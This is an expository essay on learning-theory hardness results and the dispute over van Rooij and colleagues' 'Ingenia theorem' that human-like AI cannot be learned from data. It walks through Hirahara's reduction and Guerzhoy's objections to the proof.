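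If a network trained in a reasonable time clearly beats guessing on new examples, its task is not pseudorandom, because the network can be used to distinguish the task's labels from random ones. The networks trained on true labels in the random-label experiment beat guessing in this way, which is evidence that their task is not pseudorandom.

Parity becomes easier to learn when the inputs aren't uniformly random. Suppose each bit is independently 0 with probability 90%. A guess that omits one secret position is then right 90% of the time, and one that omits two is right 82% of the time, so the learner gets credit for being nearly correct. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently under favourable assumptions about the inputs.

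Goldberg and colleagues also note that the general hardness results concern very broad classes, such as all circuits of polynomial size, and that more restricted learning tasks are more likely to have fast algorithms. This is a reason to expect that learning from photographs or texts is possible, but it doesn't guarantee it, because nobody has precisely described the restrictions they satisfy.

Some real data contain functions that people designed to be unpredictable. Web pages, for example, include encrypted messages and cryptographic checksums. If the encryption is sound, a language model without the key can't learn to decode new messages, however much text it trains on.

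## A claimed proof that human-like AI cannot be learned from data

Hardness theorems show that no fast learner can learn certain functions, but not that natural data contain such functions. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) apply a hardness theorem to human behaviour. They claim to prove that learning human-like behaviour from examples is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow too fast with the complexity of the situations for anyone to supply them. They call this the Ingenia theorem, after Dr. Ingenia, an imaginary engineer who tries to build a human-like AI by machine learning.

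Van Rooij and colleagues accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they argue that no one can find it in practice by learning from data. They conclude that AI systems of the next few decades will be at best "decoys", and that companies are wrong to say that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities, is inevitable.

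### Dr. Ingenia's task

Dr. Ingenia can draw examples from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with a behaviour that a person might show in that situation. Let B be the set of all possible behaviours and B_s the set of those that are human-like in situation s. The task, which van Rooij and colleagues call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program A of at most K bits that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

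P( A(s) is in B_s ) ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

The first term on the right is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(n) and the probability δ(n) only have to be non-negligible, meaning that they stay above 1/n^d for some fixed d when n is large. Suppose each situation is 1,000 bits long, one of the two possible behaviours is human-like, and d is 2. Dr. Ingenia then succeeds if one attempt in a million produces a program that is right 50.0001% of the time.

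The other conditions are generous too. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant details, a program that meets the standard is certain to exist, and Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Real engineers mostly train models on internet text, without knowing who wrote it or exactly what situation prompted it. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be at least as hard for real engineers. They therefore describe their result as a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI from human data. This reasoning is sound if every difference between the two tasks makes Dr. Ingenia's easier.

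Van Rooij and colleagues also apply the theorem to existing AI systems. Engineers trained all of these in a limited time, so by the theorem none of them can have solved the problem. They infer that the systems "fail to meet the low standard set in the Ingenia Theorem" and that any apparent likeness to humans will disappear under rigorous testing. They extend the argument to single abilities such as language and reasoning, because these also have to cope with an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece wouldn't help, since a quick way to make and join the pieces would be a quick way to solve the whole problem.

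### A short rule or no rule

The proof relies on a theorem about data with yes/no labels. Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, considers a distribution of labelled examples and a length limit, with a promise that one of two cases holds:

- Some fast program within the limit gets every label right.
- No program within the limit, however slow, has an accuracy above 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−δ)), where δ is a constant between 0 and 1.

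With 1,000-bit inputs and δ = 1/2, the highest accuracy in the second case is about 50.00000003%. Hirahara proves that telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. Van Rooij and colleagues call this problem Perfect-vs-Chance.

It is closely related to Kolmogorov complexity with a time limit, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string within t steps. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this can be computed by running every program up to a given length and stopping each after t steps, but the search is slow because the number of programs doubles with every extra bit. A set of labelled examples can be treated as a string with one place for every possible input, where the labels of unseen inputs are left blank. For example, 01?1?10? can be completed as 01010101. Finding the shortest fast rule that fits the examples amounts to finding the completion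 with the lowest time-limited complexity. Hirahara proves that this is NP-hard as well.

The proof uses secret keys to hide each label. Suppose three parties, A, B and C, hold shares of a secret bit, which A and B can recover together and C can recover alone. A's share is a random bit, B's is the sum of that bit and the secret (with 1 + 1 = 0), and C's is the secret itself. Each party also has a fixed random key of 10,000 bits. To encrypt a party's share, one draws 10,000 fresh random bits, takes the parity of the bits that the key selects, and adds it to the share. The random bits and the encrypted shares form the input, and the secret is the label.

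A program can predict every label if it contains C's key or the keys of both A and B. Random keys can't be compressed, so the first program takes about 10,000 bits and the second about 20,000. A program too short to hold the keys of any group that can recover the secret can predict labels hardly better than chance. The size of the smallest such group can therefore be worked out from the length of the shortest successful program. Even estimating that size is NP-hard when there are many parties and complicated rules about who may recover the secret.

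### The reduction

Van Rooij and colleagues argue by contradiction. If a fast method could solve AI-by-Learning, one could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance:

1. Treat the inputs as situations and the labels as behaviours, and run the method with K equal to the length limit.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh examples.
3. Repeat both steps many times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "a perfect rule exists" if that program clearly beats chance, and "no rule exists" otherwise.

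Suppose one run in 1,000 produces a program with 51% accuracy whenever a perfect rule exists. Then about 4,600 runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one such program. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, testing each program on about 261,000 fresh examples can distinguish 51% accuracy from 50% for all of them at 99% confidence. If no rule exists, the method has no program to find, so none passes the test. The argument resembles the earlier one that a successful learner could tell a pseudorandom function from a random one.

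These steps are correct if the method works for every distribution that Perfect-vs-Chance can supply. They then prove that no fast method solves AI-by-Learning for all of those distributions, unless every NP problem has a fast randomised solution.

### What the length limit contributes

Hirahara remarks that Gaussian elimination can easily find some rule that fits these data. In the example with three parties, each input has 30,003 bits, and the label is the parity of certain input bits. Elimination therefore finds a rule that takes 30,003 bits to store, plus a short program to apply it. It is hard to decide whether a much shorter rule would also fit them.

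Van Rooij and colleagues interpret K as computer memory and say that Dr. Ingenia can buy more. In Hirahara's hard cases, buying more memory solves the problem once K is slightly larger than a single input. Real networks usually have far more memory than that. The small Inception network in the random-label experiment takes 52.8 million bits to store, while one of its cropped photographs takes about 19,000.

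Hirahara's theorem therefore doesn't cover improper learning, where the learner may return a program of any length that runs fast enough. An argument using pseudorandom functions would cover that case but would require a stronger assumption, so the limit on program length is not the most serious problem.

Van Rooij and colleagues also write that scaling up would take an astronomical number of examples. But NP-hardness concerns computing time, and the obstacle is the time it takes to find a program that fits the examples. The finite-class bound shows that the number of examples needed is moderate. If a perfect program of a million bits exists, about 14 million examples are enough to be 99% confident that every program of that length that fits them all has a test error of at most 5%.

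### Human behaviour or any distribution?

The most important objection, made by Guerzhoy (2024) in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, is that van Rooij and colleagues give the symbol D two meanings. D is the distribution of human behaviour when they introduce the task, but in the proof it is any distribution from which a computer can draw examples efficiently. Guerzhoy quotes their appendix, which requires the method to work "regardless of the distribution".

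Dr. Ingenia only has to learn one distribution. A method that learns how people behave may fail completely on encrypted shares, and then running it in step 1 of the reduction would give no information about Perfect-vs-Chance. Requiring a method to learn every distribution makes the task much harder, and may outweigh all the generous conditions. Guerzhoy therefore rejects the claim that the result is a lower bound on the difficulty real engineers face.

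To show that something must be wrong with the proof, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, so that the situations are photographs and the behaviours are their labels. The rest of the proof stays the same, because the only property of human behaviour it uses is that a computer can sample it efficiently. The proof would then imply that learning to classify ImageNet photographs is intractable, although neural networks have done it successfully since 2012.

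Guerzhoy's second example is the task of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. This task remains easy however many pixels the image has, yet the argument would wrongly imply that it is intractable too. A defender of the argument could dismiss the ImageNet example because its photographs have a fixed size, whereas intractability is about what happens as situations become more complex, but that reply does not work against the brightness example.

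Guerzhoy compares the mistake to one about SAT, the problem of deciding whether a set of variables can be assigned true and false values that satisfy a list of conditions. SAT is NP-complete, so probably no fast method solves every case. But if each condition contains at most two variables, a fast method exists. Showing that a particular list is hard therefore requires examining that list, not just citing the NP-completeness of SAT. Van Rooij and colleagues have shown that some distributions are hard to learn, which Valiant had already pointed out in 1984, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

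Taken literally, the paper's formal standard seems easy to meet for human behaviour. Suppose a behaviour is a typed reply of 20 characters, using 26 letters and the space, which allows about 4 × 10^28 replies. Even if a million of them are human-like in each situation, random typing almost never produces one. If a person might plausibly reply "not sure" in one situation out of 100, a program that always types "not sure" beats random typing by nearly one percentage point. It meets the standard as long as this share doesn't fall too quickly as situations get longer. Nobody would call this program human-like, so the standard is too low to define the human-like AI that the theorem is supposed to be about, even though setting it so low makes the theorem look strong.

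### Obstacles to a repair

Guerzhoy describes three obstacles to repairing the proof. One is that the distribution of human behaviour has no mathematical definition, so nobody can prove that a known hard problem reduces to learning it. Human behaviour is varied, but it has too much structure to count as almost arbitrary. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people rarely write strings of random characters. Requiring D to be efficiently sampleable doesn't capture this structure, because a distribution whose behaviours come from a cryptographic hash function also meets the requirement.

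Another possible repair is to find a hard subset of human behaviour. People with pen and paper can carry out complicated procedures, perhaps including ones whose results no fast learner can predict. Guerzhoy replies that the data might include the intermediate steps, which can make learning much easier, as they do for parity. The data might also include computer code for the procedures. One can always create an impossible task by removing the helpful part of the data, such as the secret key to an encrypted message, but one must then explain why failing at that task matters.

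This repair faces another difficulty because AI-by-Learning sets a low standard and averages performance over all situations. Suppose 10% of situations involve unpredictable procedures with yes/no answers, and the learner scores 50% on those and 60% on the rest. Its average is 59%, well above chance. A hard subset would prove the theorem only if the rest of human behaviour were also hard, or if the standard required success in every kind of situation.

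The remaining obstacle Guerzhoy raises is inductive bias. By the no-free-lunch theorems, no learner is best on all tasks, but one may suit human behaviour particularly well, as convolutional networks suit photographs. Van Rooij and colleagues allow any method, including one that ignores its data and prints the right program. A hardness theorem about human behaviour alone would therefore have to restrict the learner, as would one about a single fixed parity. The existence of a learner that prints the right program doesn't help engineers, though, because nobody knows what that program is.

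Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that human-like AI can be learned from data. The structure of human behaviour might or might not make it learnable in a reasonable time, and the inductive biases needed for AGI may never be found. Guerzhoy also agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, a conclusion that doesn't depend on the Ingenia theorem.

### The dispute since 2024

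The critique appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published van Rooij and colleagues' paper. In the same year, van Rooij and Guest repeated their conclusion in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, an article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI through machine learning. In the main text, they treat the theorem as established and don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection. The closest they come to answering it is to say that the proof considers only distributions that a computer can sample efficiently. According to Guerzhoy, both the 2024 paper and van Rooij had already emphasised this point. The restriction doesn't single out human behaviour, as the examples with hash functions and image brightness show.

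*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) adds an argument from evolution. A physical process on Earth produced human minds. If producing them is intractable whenever P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or something extraordinarily unlikely happened. Guerzhoy finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe that the unlikely event happened.

This argument is relevant to the 2024 paper's broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but less relevant to AI-by-Learning, because evolution didn't learn from samples of human behaviour. Another weakness is that intractability describes how difficulty grows with problem size, so one success at one size can't refute it. For the same reason, intractability can't be used to predict failure at that size.

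Van Rooij and colleagues need a prediction of that kind to support their claim about the next few decades, and the theorem doesn't provide one. The hard cases in Hirahara's construction seem far from everyday situations. With 100 parties, one-bit shares and δ = 1/2, each key has at least 1.6 billion bits, and a single input takes about 20 gigabytes.

### Performance and human-like cognition

Existing systems are evidence against the claim that no AI can meet the theorem's standard. Human-written text is a record of human behaviour, and language models predict it far better than chance, as the earlier loss figures show. Current systems also match or exceed skilled people on many tasks, and they have kept improving on longer and more complicated ones since 2024. This counts against van Rooij and colleagues' statement that the performance of AI systems "cannot scale up", though it doesn't prove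 that improvement will continue until AI can do everything people can.

Van Rooij and colleagues cite studies in which AI systems that looked human-like made very different errors from people under closer testing. These studies are evidence about the systems they examined, but their results don't follow from the Ingenia theorem, which would hold even if machine learning could reproduce human behaviour perfectly and failed only on encrypted shares.

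High performance doesn't show that a system thinks as people do, either. Van Rooij and colleagues give the example of sorting a list, which many algorithms can do with identical results, so the sorted list doesn't reveal which one produced it. A Radboud University statement about the 2026 article gives the similar example of tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. This is a good reason not to treat an accurate model of behaviour as an explanation of the mind, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. But it can't be used to defend the theorem against evidence of high performance, because AI-by-Learning defines success entirely by a program's outputs. A program that produced the right behaviour by a completely different method from the human brain's would still solve Dr. Ingenia's problem.
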